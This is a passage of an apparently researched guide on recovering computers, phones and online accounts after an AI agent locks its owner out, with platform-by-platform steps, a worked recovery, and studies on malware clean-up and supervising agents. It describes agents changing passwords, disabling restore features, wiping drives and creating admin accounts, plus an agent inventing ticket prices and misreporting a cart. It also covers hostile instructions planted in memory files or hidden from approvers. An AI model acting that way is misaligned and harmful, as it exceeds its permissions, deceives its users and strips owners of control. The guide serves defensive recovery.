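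Holding down the power button turns off a Windows computer even if it has frozen. To reach the recovery environment, the owner turns the computer on and holds the button again as soon as the logo appears. After two interrupted starts, the third should open the Automatic Repair screen, according to Microsoft's *Windows recovery environment*. The owner can also get there without interrupting startup by holding Shift while choosing Restart from the power menu on the sign-in screen. Neither method needs the login password.

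From there, the owner can start safe mode, which loads only basic services and drivers. Microsoft also offers a version with networking, but the plain one is better here because it keeps the agent offline. Safe mode erases nothing and is useful for removing a start-up entry. The owner still has to log in, so safe mode doesn't bypass a changed password.

If the laptop uses a Microsoft account, the owner can reset the password from any browser, including one on a clean phone. The laptop then has to go online to accept the new password, which may put the agent back online too. An owner who suspects a hijacking should use the new password to get the BitLocker key, then reinstall Windows instead of logging straight back in to the laptop.

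A local account exists only on the computer. Microsoft's *Change or reset your local account password in Windows* gives two ways to reset its password: answering security questions or using a reset disk made earlier. An agent that has read years of the owner's email may be able to answer those questions as well as the owner can.

The repair options have quite different effects on files and on the agent.

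| Windows option | Effect on files | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safe mode | None | Most start-up programs don't load |
| Reinstalling through Windows Update | Keeps files, apps and settings | Stays |
| System Restore | Keeps personal files | May stay |
| Point-in-time restore | Loses changes since the restore point | Stays if it was there at that point |
| Reset, keeping files | Keeps files, removes apps | Memory and token files may stay |
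| Reset, removing everything | Erases files | Should go |
| Clean installation from a USB drive | Erases the selected drive | Goes from that drive |

Windows' new point-in-time restore is very useful for a recent lockout because it returns the whole Windows drive to an earlier state, including local passwords. If the agent changed a login password yesterday, the old one works again. It cannot undo a change to a Microsoft account password, which Microsoft keeps on its own servers. It also wouldn't have helped Tassos, the photographer whose D: drive an agent wiped, because it restores only the drive that holds Windows.

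According to Microsoft's *Point-in-time restore for Windows*, the feature makes a restore point about every 24 hours and deletes each one after 72, so the oldest is normally 48 to 72 hours old. An owner can expect to undo a change from the past two days, might be able to undo one from the third day, and cannot undo anything older. Windows may delete points early if the disk fills up. The feature is on by default on home computers with a Windows drive of at least 200 GB.

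Only administrators, including an agent with administrator rights, can change the restore feature's settings. If the agent turned the feature off three days before locking the owner out, no restore points would be left. The agent could also have disabled the recovery environment or created a second administrator account for itself.

An owner who suspects this kind of tampering should not use the built-in reset, because it normally reinstalls Windows from files on the same computer. Microsoft's *Recovery options in Windows* recommends a clean installation from a USB drive if malware survives a virus scan. The owner can prepare the drive, which needs at least 8 GB of space, on another working PC with a download from Microsoft. The setup program can sometimes keep files and apps, so the owner has to choose the clean installation option. Recovery typically takes between 30 minutes and two hours.

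### Mac

The owner can turn off a Mac by holding the power or Touch ID button for up to 10 seconds. On a Mac with an Apple chip, they then hold the same button until ["Loading startup options"](Apple) appears and choose Options to start recovery. To use safe mode, they select the normal disk instead and hold Shift. Safe mode skips login items, but the owner should still look for OpenClaw's gateway in Activity Monitor because launchd starts it separately.

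Apple's *If you forgot your Mac login password* describes several ways to reset the password without erasing anything. After up to three wrong attempts, the login window may offer a reset using the Apple Account or the FileVault key. If it doesn't, the owner can use the "Forgot all passwords?" button in the recovery environment, or type `resetpassword` in its Terminal to open another reset tool. An owner who can log in to a different administrator account can change the password in settings.

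Two prompts may appear during recovery and alarm an owner who already fears a hijacking. One is to "deactivate" the Mac, which is temporary. The other is to create a new keychain, the encrypted store for saved passwords. The owner should agree, although passwords saved only in the old keychain may then be inaccessible.

The Eclectic Light Company's *Gain access to a locked Mac with Recovery Assistant* (2025) notes that these methods require the owner to remember the Apple Account details or have the recovery key. Someone with neither has to either erase the Mac or ask Apple to recover the account.

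Erasing the Mac removes all its user accounts and data. Reinstalling macOS may then require the Apple Account, so it makes sense to recover that account before erasing.

Resetting the password doesn't remove the agent, which can start again at the next login. Reinstalling macOS without erasing the disk doesn't remove it either, because the owner's files and settings stay in place. An agent with administrator rights could have created another account, changed other users' passwords or deleted backups on a connected drive. If it knew a login password, it could also have replaced the FileVault key.

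### Android and iPhone

Holding the power button for about 30 seconds, together with volume down on some models, forces most Android phones to restart. On many models, touching and holding the on-screen "Power off" or "Restart" option brings up the choice to restart in safe mode. Safe mode disables downloaded apps without erasing anything, so an agent that works by pressing buttons in other apps can't interfere while the owner uninstalls it.

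The owner can also interrupt an Android agent with Remote Lock, which locks the phone's screen from any web browser. Google's *Protect your personal data against theft* explains that the owner needs only to enter the phone number and pass a short test to show that they are human, but they must set the feature up beforehand and can use it only twice in 24 hours. Stanetsky, Ferracioli and colleagues (2026), in *New Android Theft Protection Feature Updates*, announced an optional security question, which should stop other people who know the number from locking the phone. A locked screen keeps the agent from tapping buttons but may not stop its work in the background.

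An ordinary Android app cannot change the phone's PIN directly. An agent that can operate the screen could try to change it through Settings, but would need the current PIN. If the PIN changes, the owner generally has to erase the phone, either remotely through their Google account or from the recovery menu, which they open by holding a combination of buttons while the phone starts.

On an iPhone, the owner forces a restart by pressing volume up, then volume down, and then holding the side button until the Apple logo appears. iPhones have no safe mode for owners, but they have less need for one because ordinary apps cannot change the passcode or control other apps. If someone else changes the passcode, the owner may be able to use the old one to set a new one within 72 hours. After that, the owner has to erase the phone from its lockout screen or restore it with a computer, which downloads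 a fresh copy of the system from Apple.

The account lock takes effect after the phone is erased. Apple keeps a record on its servers of which account a phone belongs to, and the phone checks that record during setup. Android keeps its record in a part of the phone's storage that a reset from the recovery menu doesn't clear. Both systems stop a thief from wiping a phone and selling it as new, but they also lock out an owner who wipes the phone before recovering the account. If a hijacker had put their own account on the phone, the lock could be tied to that account instead. The owner would then need the maker's help, and proof of purchase would matter.

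### Recovering an account from a clean device

Google and Microsoft both try to check that the person recovering an account is its usual user. Google's *Tips to complete account recovery steps* recommends using a familiar device, browser and location, and Microsoft gives similar advice for its recovery form. The most familiar device may be the laptop that the agent controls, so the best choice is a phone that the owner has used for years and the agent has never accessed, used at home if possible. A borrowed phone is just as free of the agent, but Google and Microsoft have less reason to trust it.

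Three methods work well if the owner has set them up in advance. Backup codes are single-use codes that replace a text message or an app prompt. They are safest on paper, since an agent can read them if they are stored in a file. A hardware key is a small physical device that proves its holder is present without revealing a secret that software can copy. A recovery contact is a trusted person who can confirm the owner's identity.

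Google lets an account owner add up to 10 recovery contacts, as described in *Add, manage & use recovery contacts*. When the owner can't sign in, Google shows them a number that expires after 15 minutes. The owner gives the number to a contact, who has to pick it from three numbers on their own device. Reading it out over the phone is safer than emailing it, because an agent may be able to see the email. A new contact can't help until seven days after accepting the invitation, and an owner who is already locked out can't add one.

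Microsoft offers a 25-digit recovery code for its accounts. Creating a new code cancels the old one, so an agent with access to the account could have made the owner's printed copy useless. If the account uses two-step verification, which requires a second proof such as a texted code as well as the password, the owner may also have to wait 30 days after using the recovery code.

If the agent has replaced the phone number or email address on an account, the old ones may still work for a while.

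| Account | After a change to the recovery details | If the owner has lost the usual methods |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Codes may still go to the old details for 7 days | Questions online, then a possible hold of hours or days |
| Microsoft | A removed method still works for 30 days | A form with a reply within 24 hours, unless two-step verification is on |
| Apple | Possible waits under Stolen Device Protection | Account recovery, which can take several days or more |

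If an agent replaces a Google recovery number on Monday, the owner may be able to use the old number only until the following Monday, which is a good reason to act quickly. According to Google's *Set up recovery options*, a new number can also take up to seven days to take effect, although a trusted passkey or hardware key may speed this up.

Microsoft's rules depend on how much the agent changed. Microsoft's *What does "Scheduled for removal" mean?* explains that if the agent removed one sign-in method, the owner can still use it to sign in and cancel the removal. If the agent replaced all the sign-in methods, Microsoft restricts the account for 30 days and sends alerts to the old contact details. Microsoft's *What does "Security info change is still pending" mean?* includes a link for reporting that someone else made the change.

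Nobody can change the password during those 30 days, which limits an intruder but also stops the owner from shutting the intruder out. Anyone already signed in can keep reading the Outlook mail unless the account has two-step verification, in which case nobody can access the mail or the other services until the wait ends or someone cancels the change.

On Microsoft's recovery form, the owner enters details such as exact email subject lines and old passwords. They can try twice a day, and wrong guesses don't count against them. But if two-step verification is on and the owner has lost every verification method, Microsoft won't help, so turning it on can make a lockout permanent for someone with only one phone and no backup.

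Google can also delay a recovery request. *Why your account recovery request is delayed* says the delay gives the real owner time to deny a false request, and may be longer for people who use two-step verification. Google sends a notice of the request using the account's recovery details. If an agent can read the recovery mailbox, it could use the notice to deny the owner's request, so the owner may have to secure that mailbox first.

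Apple's *If you forgot your password and can't sign in* explains how to start account recovery on a borrowed device or at an Apple Store. But Apple cancels the request if anyone uses the account during the wait, according to guidance quoted in *Recovering Apple ID without access to iCloud email*, a thread on its user forum. An agent running on a Mac could therefore cancel the recovery just by keeping the Mac active. *Account Recovery thoroughly explained*, a guide by a forum user, recommends turning off every other trusted device until recovery finishes.

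### Fingerprints, faces and delays

Stolen Device Protection and Identity Check are designed to stop a thief who has watched someone type a passcode and then taken the phone. Fleishman's *Stolen Device Protection may protect you from accessing your own device* describes how such thieves could use an iPhone passcode to take over the owner's Apple Account. Apple responded by requiring the owner's face or fingerprint, which the thief doesn't have. An agent that has learned the passcode is in much the same position as the thief, except that it usually acts while the phone is at home.

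Stolen Device Protection normally adds extra checks only when the iPhone is away from familiar places. According to Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone*, opening saved passwords or erasing the phone then requires Face ID or Touch ID, and the passcode won't work instead. Changing the Apple Account password or the phone's passcode, or enrolling the phone in device management, requires a Face ID or Touch ID scan, a one-hour wait and a second scan. At home, the passcode is enough for all of these unless the owner has set the protection to "Always".

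An ordinary iPhone app couldn't tap the buttons that make these changes. The owner's Mac is a bigger risk. iPhone Mirroring lets people operate a phone from a Mac, and an agent on that Mac could try to do the same. The agent could also try to change the Apple Account password in the Mac's own settings. Apple blocks such changes on its account website while the protection is on and may delay them on a new device. Apple doesn't mention an extra check on a Mac the owner already uses.

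An agent with Android's accessibility permission may be able to open Settings and make changes. Identity Check should stop it from changing the PIN, factory resetting the phone or removing a Google account, because away from trusted places the phone requires a fingerprint or face for each of these. Stanetsky and colleagues report that the check now also covers every app that uses Android's standard fingerprint and face prompt, including many banking apps.

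Google's list of actions protected by Identity Check leaves out passwords that Chrome fills in automatically, so an agent operating the browser could still log in to websites. Anyone with the Google account password can also turn Identity Check off without a biometric scan, though two-step verification adds a second proof of identity. An agent that knows the password and can read the verification codes could meet both requirements.

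The agent could also wait for the owner to provide the scan. A fingerprint proves that the owner touched the sensor, but not that they understood what they were approving. Testers who broke into agent products for IBM exploited a similar weakness by hiding instructions from the developer who had to approve the task. Apple's one-hour delay protects better against this trick because the agent would have to fool the owner twice, and the owner would have an hour in between to notice.

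Both features make a permanent takeover of the phone or account harder, but neither limits what an agent can do with access it already has, such as a token for the mailbox.

These protections can also get in the owner's way. Fleishman's iPhone has failed several times to recognise his home as a familiar location. University System of New Hampshire's *Security Delays with Stolen Device Protection* warns that the delay applies everywhere if the owner turns off location services. An owner in a hurry to change a password may therefore have to wait an hour, although arriving at a familiar place can end the wait early.

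Many owners may not know whether Stolen Device Protection is on. MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Enables Stolen Device Protection by Default for All iPhones* (2026) reported in February that Apple was turning it on for everyone, but Fleishman could find no confirmation from Apple. Apple's business release notes, quoted by 9to5Mac, confirm it for devices that update from iOS 26.4 to 26.4.1. Owners can quickly check in the Face ID & Passcode settings. For someone who runs an agent on a Mac with the same Apple Account, the "Always" setting is worth the occasional hour's wait.

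### A worked recovery

Suppose Ana signs in to her Windows 11 laptop with a Microsoft account, and Microsoft sends its security codes to her Gmail address. The laptop rejects her password, and so does Gmail. Her agent could read her mail, so it or someone controlling it could have used an emailed code to reset her Microsoft password, then changed the Gmail password in the browser. She has a phone the agent has never had access to and a week-old backup on an unplugged drive.

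1. **Turn the laptop off and leave it off.** Ana holds the power button, because she can't log in to stop the agent any other way. She may lose unsaved work. Somebody could still be using a copied token elsewhere, so she moves on to the accounts straight away.

2. **Recover Gmail from the phone, at home.** Gmail comes first because Microsoft's codes go there. Even if the agent replaced her recovery number, Google may still send codes to the old one for seven days. If Google puts the request on hold, she watches for its notices and tries again if she finds another way to prove who she is.

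3. **Lock everyone else out of Gmail.** She changes the password, removes unfamiliar recovery details and prints new backup codes. She also clears out sessions, connected apps and forwarding rules, as in any clean-up. Otherwise the agent, or someone with its tokens, could intercept the next reset code.

4. **Recover the Microsoft account from the phone.** She resets the password and cancels any removal of her sign-in methods that she didn't request. If the agent replaced all of them, she reports it and may have to wait up to 30 days.

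5. **Write down the BitLocker key.** She needs it to read the files on the laptop, and the Microsoft account may have the only copy.

6. **Make a Windows installation drive on a borrowed PC.** Her phone is fine for the accounts but isn't a practical way to make this drive. She doesn't use the laptop itself, because the agent could have tampered with its recovery files.

7. **Copy the last week's files.** She starts the laptop from the USB drive, chooses "Repair my PC", opens Command Prompt and enters the BitLocker key. She can then copy documents and photos to a spare drive. The installed copy of Windows never starts, so the agent doesn't either. If typing commands is too daunting, a repair shop can do this step, or she can accept losing a week of work.

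8. **Install Windows from scratch.** She picks the clean option, which erases the laptop's drive. Point-in-time restore would be quicker but could bring the agent back along with the old settings.

9. **Restore documents, but not apps and settings.** Windows Backup can bring apps and settings back automatically, so she declines that. Her own backup may contain the agent's folder if the agent was already there a week ago. She connects the backup drive only now, when nothing on the laptop can damage it.

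If Google and Microsoft recognise her phone, Ana could finish all of this in a day. If she faces a 30-day wait at step 4, she could keep the laptop off until it ends to save the last week's files, or erase it now and rely on the backup. Most people would probably be better off erasing it, unless those files are very valuable.

### The same recovery with no second device

If the laptop is Ana's only device, she still turns it off first, because the agent could read each new password she typed while recovering her accounts on it.

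She needs to borrow a phone from someone she trusts and should use it at her own home, so that she is at least signing in from a familiar location. A private browser window keeps her passwords out of the phone's saved data, as long as she signs out afterwards. If she has a SIM card for her old number, she can put it in the borrowed phone to receive codes.

Without that number, she could still get into Gmail quickly if she had printed a backup code or set up a hardware key. A recovery contact would also work if she had added one at least a week earlier. With none of these, she has to answer Google's questions as well as she can and may wait several days. If her Microsoft account uses two-step verification and the agent removed her verification methods more than 30 days ago, she may never get the account back.

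In that case, she can still make a USB installer on the friend's PC, erase the laptop and set it up with a new account. She keeps the week-old backup but loses the newer files, because the BitLocker key was in the lost account. If she has a Mac, she shouldn't erase it until she has recovered the Apple Account, since the erased Mac may require that account before she can reinstall macOS.

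## How well ordinary people clean a compromised device: field measurements and user studies

Ana has to complete nine steps in roughly the right order while worrying about her accounts. Nobody has measured how many owners of AI agents could complete such a recovery. The nearest evidence comes from people removing malware, clinics for victims of partner surveillance, and laboratory studies of people checking an agent's work. People do surprisingly well when unplugging a device solves the problem, but much worse when the problem survives a restart.

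### Removing Mirai

Mirai is malware that took over millions of internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) worked with a European internet provider and randomly divided 123 customers with Mirai-infected devices at home into three groups. The provider cut one group off from nearly all of the internet and showed them a page about the infection. It emailed the same information to the second group and told the third group nothing for two weeks.

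| What the provider did | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Sent an email | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Cut off the connection and explained why | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |

Disconnecting customers worked, while emailing them made no measurable difference. When the researchers later interviewed emailed customers, only half remembered receiving the email, and some recipients thought it was a scam.

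The 74% who got rid of Mirai without any warning are harder to explain. Mirai stays in a device's working memory, so switching the device off removes it. When Çetin and colleagues infected seven devices in a laboratory, a restart stopped the malware on all of them, but six caught it again, on average within 2 to 47 minutes of reconnecting. Yet only 5 of 97 customers in an earlier part of the study showed signs of a new infection over the next five months, and the researchers could not explain why there were so few.

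Many customers got rid of the infection even though they misunderstood which device had it. About a third of those who lost their connection told the provider they had run an antivirus scan on their PC, which does nothing for an infected camera. These customers took longer, but about 90% of them were clean within two weeks, the same as everyone else. Many had also unplugged the camera or storage drive. Customers' confidence in their computer skills was unrelated to whether they succeeded.

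Unplugging a computer also stops an agent running on it, even if the owner misdiagnoses the problem, but the owner is less likely to be warned about an agent than about Mirai. An internet provider can learn of a Mirai infection because infected devices scan the internet for other devices to infect. An agent deleting email through the owner's account produces much the same traffic as one tidying the inbox as instructed.

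### Malware that survives a restart

QSnatch is a closer match for a misbehaving agent. It infects network storage drives made by QNAP, steals passwords and changes the drives' scheduled tasks. It can also redirect software updates and block QNAP's removal tool. *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me* (Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues, 2022) compared 228 customers of a Dutch internet provider who had QSnatch with 107 who had Mirai and 425 who had Windows malware. On average, QSnatch lasted five times as long as Mirai and three times as long as the Windows malware. After 180 days, 30% of the QSnatch customers still had it.

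QNAP's instructions for removing QSnatch contained 84 actions, which the provider condensed to nine steps. Most of the 57 customers whom Rodríguez and colleagues interviewed said the steps weren't particularly difficult, but the majority of them worked in IT. People with less technical experience might have found the steps harder.

Many of these infections probably lasted so long partly because customers didn't know about them. The provider was changing its systems and sent some of the warnings late, and customers generally cleaned their drives soon after a warning arrived. The long infections therefore don't necessarily mean that people tried and failed to remove the malware. Email seems to have been more useful for QSnatch than for Mirai, perhaps because QSnatch never goes away by itself and these customers knew what to do.

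A neglected infection can last for years. The Windows worm Conficker, which appeared in 2008, turned off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs and blocked security websites. Defenders took over the internet addresses it used to receive orders, and its makers eventually abandoned it. Six years later, nearly a million machines were still infected, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015).

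The number of machines infected with Conficker fell by an estimated 37% a year in the median country. At that rate, half are still infected after a year and a half, and a quarter after three years. Germany, Japan and several other countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but Conficker did not disappear any faster there. In many countries it disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, so its victims were apparently less likely than other people to replace their computers.

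Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous, and its victims had little reason to notice it. What an agent leaves on a device could be overlooked in the same way. People will deal with an agent that is deleting their email, but a working token or an extra start-up entry could remain for years without visible trouble.

Sasaki, Inazawa and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Infected?*, ran a free website where people in Japan could check their home devices. It found malware on the networks of 171 of its 114,747 users. Of the 67 who later returned for a valid second check, 59 (88%) were clean, but they made up only 35% of everyone with malware. Some of the other 104 probably fixed the problem too, but neither they nor the researchers had confirmed it.

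The researchers also surveyed people whose repairs they couldn't confirm, including people whose devices had security weaknesses but no malware. Just over half had tried to fix the problem, and 17% of those had not finished, mostly because they couldn't identify or operate the right device. Of those who had not tried, 30% said they didn't know how. Sasaki and colleagues also cite an earlier study that watched 17 people attempt a clean-up. Only four completed all the steps.

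Ransomware on Android phones was more like a full lockout. In 2015 the security company ESET described Lockerpin, malware that covered a request for administrator rights with a fake update message. People who tapped the button gave it permission to change their PIN. It chose a random PIN and didn't send it to the attackers, so paying the ransom could not unlock the phone. Most owners could get back in only by resetting the phone, which erased their files.

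Analyses of the Lockerpin malware explain how it locked phones, but they don't measure how many owners recovered. The most useful lesson for the owner of an agent is that the malware didn't have to break into the phone's settings, because the phone's owner had unknowingly given it permission to change them. Android 7 stopped apps from replacing an existing PIN this way.

### Cleaning or rebuilding

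After regaining access to a device, the owner can clean it by finding and removing what the agent left behind, or rebuild it by erasing everything and reinstalling the system. Cleaning is less disruptive, but the owner has to find every harmful change. If the agent left ten harmful changes and the owner has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all ten is only 35% (0.9^10). With three changes, it is 73%.

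Official advice generally favours rebuilding a device after a serious compromise. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends this when an attacker has had administrator access or has replaced system files. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises wiping infected devices and reinstalling the operating system.

The case for rebuilding is strong if an agent could run commands under the owner's account. Even without administrator rights, it could change the owner's documents, browser settings and the files that run whenever a terminal opens. An antivirus scan may miss these changes because they can look like ordinary settings, and the owner may have asked for some of them. Conficker also turned off security software, and an agent with administrator rights could do the same.

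Cleaning is reasonable after a simple mistake by an agent with limited access. If an agent could only sort photos in one folder and moved some to the wrong place, erasing the laptop would be excessive. Rebuilding makes more sense if the agent had administrator rights, if someone may have hijacked it, or if the owner can't tell what it changed.

### What a backup can bring back

Restoring a backup can put the agent back on a rebuilt device. A full-system backup made while the agent was installed includes the agent's start-up entry, memory and tokens.

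| Part of the backup | What may return with it | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and photos | Altered files, or hidden instructions | Restore them, and compare important files with older copies |
| The agent's data folder | Bad instructions, scheduled jobs and tokens | Leave it out |
| Apps and settings | Start-up entries and browser extensions | Download the apps again and set them up by hand |
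| The whole system | All of the above | Use only a copy from before the agent was installed |

The agent's memory files need particular care because an antivirus program is unlikely to flag an English sentence. If an attacker has gotten an agent to remember to forward invoices to a certain address, the agent may start forwarding them again after the owner reinstalls it and restores its memory. Reading the file first helps, but the file may contain only a link to the harmful rules, as Ash's did in *Agents of Chaos*. An owner who wants to keep some preferences can type them into a new file.

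A new agent could also follow hostile instructions in restored documents, so the owner should wait before giving it access to those files, especially if a document or email may have caused the original hijacking.

Syncing can undo a clean-up even if no one restores a backup. A browser may reinstall the owner's old extensions when they sign in, and an online storage service may download the agent's folder again. The owner can check both from a clean device before signing in on the rebuilt computer. If the owner also cancels the agent's tokens first, any copies in the backup will no longer work.

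### Clinics for victims of partner surveillance

Rebuilding a laptop doesn't help much if someone else can still log in to the owner's accounts. Victims of partner surveillance often have this problem, because an abusive partner may know their passwords, pay for their phone or have set it up. An agent can have similar advantages, since the owner gave it access to the accounts.

Havron, Freed and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical Computer Security for Victims of Intimate Partner Violence*, designed and tested a service for victims in New York City. Volunteers with technical training asked each client about their concerns and drew a map of their devices, accounts and family connections. They then checked the devices for spyware and looked through account settings, explained what they had found, and discussed what the client could do.

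Clients usually did not change settings until they had made a safety plan with a support worker who knew their history. Removing spyware can alert an abuser and lead to violence, so some clients left with their devices unchanged. The volunteers encouraged clients to photograph evidence before deleting anything.

The service saw 44 clients with 105 devices and found security problems for 23 of the clients. Fourteen had passwords that the abuser might know or guess, and twelve had unfamiliar devices connected to their accounts. Only three had possible spyware. Searching the phone for a malicious app would therefore have missed most of the problems.

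The map was useful because access to one account often gave access to another. Some clients had emailed new passwords to themselves through an account the abuser might have been reading. Others kept a list of passwords in a file that synced to a compromised iCloud account. An owner recovering a device from an agent could easily make the same mistake by saving new passwords in a folder the agent can still read.

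An owner can work in much the same order: list the devices and accounts, check who has access, decide what to change first, and only then change it. The main exception is an agent that is still doing damage, which the owner should stop immediately. There is also usually no risk of violence from an agent. But if a partner or family member may have installed the agent or be controlling it, then before removing anything the owner should talk to a domestic violence service, preferably using a device that person has never used.

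These results don't show that people can do the work alone. Each consultation involved two or three researchers and lasted 30 minutes to two hours. Even so, the researchers couldn't explain what was happening to two of the clients. The study also didn't measure whether abusers lost access in the months that followed.

### Whether people notice an agent's mistakes

Owners can act sooner if they notice a problem while the agent is working, but studies suggest that people supervising agents often miss mistakes that don't cause an obvious failure.

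In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew at least basic Python each used an agent to complete six programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions, but participants found and fixed the error in 28 of 71 cases. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed it.

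Technical knowledge helped participants fix the hidden errors. Beginners fixed 17% of them and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent nearly twice as long on tasks in which they found the error (10.8 minutes) as on tasks in which they didn't (5.8 minutes).

People readily noticed errors that caused a check to fail, and this may have made them more careful for a while. They fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when there was a correct task in between. The samples are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but the pattern is a good reason to look for what else the agent left behind straight after an obvious failure. For example, someone who finds hundreds of emails missing could also check for a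 new forwarding rule, which is easy to miss.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that operates a web browser while the user watches or does something else. Twelve employees of a large technology company gave it ordinary tasks, such as working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium task ended in a wrong answer. The agent often made up a child's ticket price when it couldn't find one, and only half of the affected users noticed.

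One participant ordering food read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed this, although the cart contained only two. An owner who checks a clean-up by reading the agent's log could make the same mistake.

The researchers then designed a clearer display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another twelve people tested it and found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than users of the older display that the agent was right. A clear summary can therefore make an owner feel safer without making them much better at finding mistakes.

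Neither study measured how quickly someone could stop an agent that was causing damage. Many participants in the browser study wanted to leave the agent running while they did other work, so they would be unlikely to stop it quickly.

### Asking a chatbot for repairs

Many owners will probably ask a chatbot what to do, but there is little good evidence on how often this works. Sasaki and colleagues found that people often don't know how to start, and a chatbot could help with that. It can explain an unfamiliar setting or turn long instructions into steps for a particular device. But someone without technical experience may not recognise when it suggests a wrong command, and a command that erases a drive takes effect immediately.

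Offers of help can also come from the attacker. In 2009 Conficker's makers used the worm to install a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and nearly a million people bought it. Using a chatbot on the affected computer is also risky, because the agent may be able to read the conversation or change what appears on the screen. The owner should ask from a clean device, and check any command that deletes files or changes a password against the manufacturer's instructions.

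Some owners may let a second agent make the repairs. This usually worked for setup problems in *Agents of Chaos*, but on a personal laptop the second agent would need much the same access as the misbehaving one. It would also have to read the files the first agent left behind, including any hostile instructions in them.

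## Remote locking, wiping and revocation: what happened when they were used

An owner who can't clean a device may want somebody else to lock it, wipe it or remove a program remotely. Employers, software companies and police have already used such methods on stolen phones, unwanted apps and malware, and have sometimes seriously harmed people who had done nothing wrong.

### How device management works

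Most remote wipes of work phones and laptops go through device management software. The user first enrols the device, which means agreeing to let an organisation manage it. On a personal iPhone, this usually involves downloading a profile from an employer and approving it in Settings. The profile is a small file that contains the management server's address and lists what the server may do. Its digital signature shows who issued it and that nobody has changed it since, though a dishonest company can sign a profile too. The phone also gets a certificate to identify itself to the server.

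When an administrator presses "wipe", the server wakes the phone through Apple's push notification service. The phone then collects the command from the server, carries it out and reports back, according to Apple's *commands and queries*. Apple says the push message only prompts the phone to contact the server over a secure connection. Because the message doesn't contain the command, a faked one would not wipe a phone. To wipe one, an attacker would need control of the server or of an administrator's account.

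A phone that is switched off can't receive a wipe command. In Intune, Microsoft's management service, the command stays pending until the device checks in or its management certificate expires, according to Microsoft's *Troubleshooting device actions in Intune*. The certificate lasts a year and renews annually, so a phone that has spent three months in a drawer may erase itself soon after its owner turns it on. This works well against a thief who keeps a phone offline for a week, but a mistaken wipe stays pending too. An owner who suspects one should keep the phone offline, copy anything valuable to a computer by cable, and try to remove the management profile before reconnecting.

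Besides wiping a device, administrators can use Apple's commands to clear a phone's passcode, create an administrator account on a Mac and turn on remote desktop access. The available commands depend on how the device was enrolled. "Supervised" devices, which an organisation normally owns, accept the most. User Enrolment, a lighter version for employees' own devices, lets administrators lock the device and add or remove work apps, but not erase the whole phone.

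Intune similarly separates "Wipe", which resets the device to its factory settings, from "Retire", which removes the company's apps and data and leaves personal files alone. Microsoft recommends "Retire" for personally owned devices, but an administrator can use either on a personal phone that is fully enrolled.

### Removing a profile the owner did not want

A scammer, a former employer or an abusive partner could have enrolled a device, and so could an agent that operates the screen and knows the password. The owner can check in settings whether the device is enrolled.

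| Device | Where to look | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone or iPad | General, then VPN & Device Management | Select the profile, then Remove Management |
| Mac | General, then Device Management | Select the profile and remove it |
| Windows | Accounts, then Access work or school | Select the account, then Disconnect |
| Android | Search settings for "work profile" and "device admin apps" | Remove the work profile, or turn off the app's admin access |

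On an iPhone or iPad that isn't supervised, anyone who knows the passcode can remove a manually installed profile, even if its maker set it to block removal. Removing one on a Mac requires a local administrator's name and password, according to Apple. If the agent has changed that password, the owner has to reset it first.

Supervised devices are harder to recover. An iPhone supervised by an organisation shows a notice at the top of Settings. Erasing the phone may not help, because Apple's servers can put it back under the same organisation's management during setup, and only the organisation can release it. People who buy second-hand work phones sometimes have this problem.

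Before removing anything, the owner should photograph the profile's details, including the organisation's name. If the profile belongs to a real employer, removing it usually deletes work email and apps, so it is worth asking the IT department first unless a wipe seems imminent.

### Whether a relative or a repair shop could use it for a rescue

Some of these commands could help a locked-out owner. If an agent changed a Mac's login password, an administrator could create a new account on the Mac to let the owner in. An administrator could also clear an iPhone's passcode so that the owner wouldn't have to erase the phone.

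However, someone has to enrol the device before the lockout, because enrolment needs the owner's approval on the device itself. Apple's developer documentation also states that device management is for enterprise use only, so a family can't count on getting it. A repair shop could manage its own computers this way, but enrolling its customers' devices would let anyone who stole the shop's password wipe them all.

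A relative can help more safely by being a recovery contact for the owner's account. On a computer, the owner can create a second administrator account and give the relative its password on paper. An agent could change that password only if it had administrator rights.

Apple and Google also let owners lock or erase a lost device through Find My and Find Hub, without an employer's involvement. These services have the same weakness on a smaller scale. In August 2012, hackers got into the Apple account of Mat Honan, a writer for *Wired*, and remotely erased his iPhone, iPad and MacBook, mainly to stop him from recovering his Twitter account. An agent that can sign in to the owner's Apple or Google account might be able to do the same.

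### Phone kill switches and theft

The biggest experiment with remote locks was aimed at phone theft. In May 2014, Minnesota passed the first US law requiring phones to have a kill switch, which makes a stolen phone unusable. California followed that August. Both laws applied to smartphones made from July 2015. California's was stricter because it required the phone to prompt its owner to turn on the lock during setup, and the lock to survive a factory reset.

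Apple had already introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. The figures that officials and campaigners usually cite are for the period just after that.

| Place | What changed | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | iPhone thefts in the year after Activation Lock | 40% |
| New York | iPhone thefts in the year after Activation Lock | 25% |
| London | Smartphone thefts in the year after Activation Lock | About 50% |
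| United States | Stolen phones, 3.1 million in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014 (Consumer Reports estimates) | 32% |

These falls all happened before the two laws took effect, so the laws' requirements can't have caused them. The prospect of legislation may have helped, since prosecutors in several cities had been pressing phone makers to act, and the industry made a voluntary pledge in April 2014.

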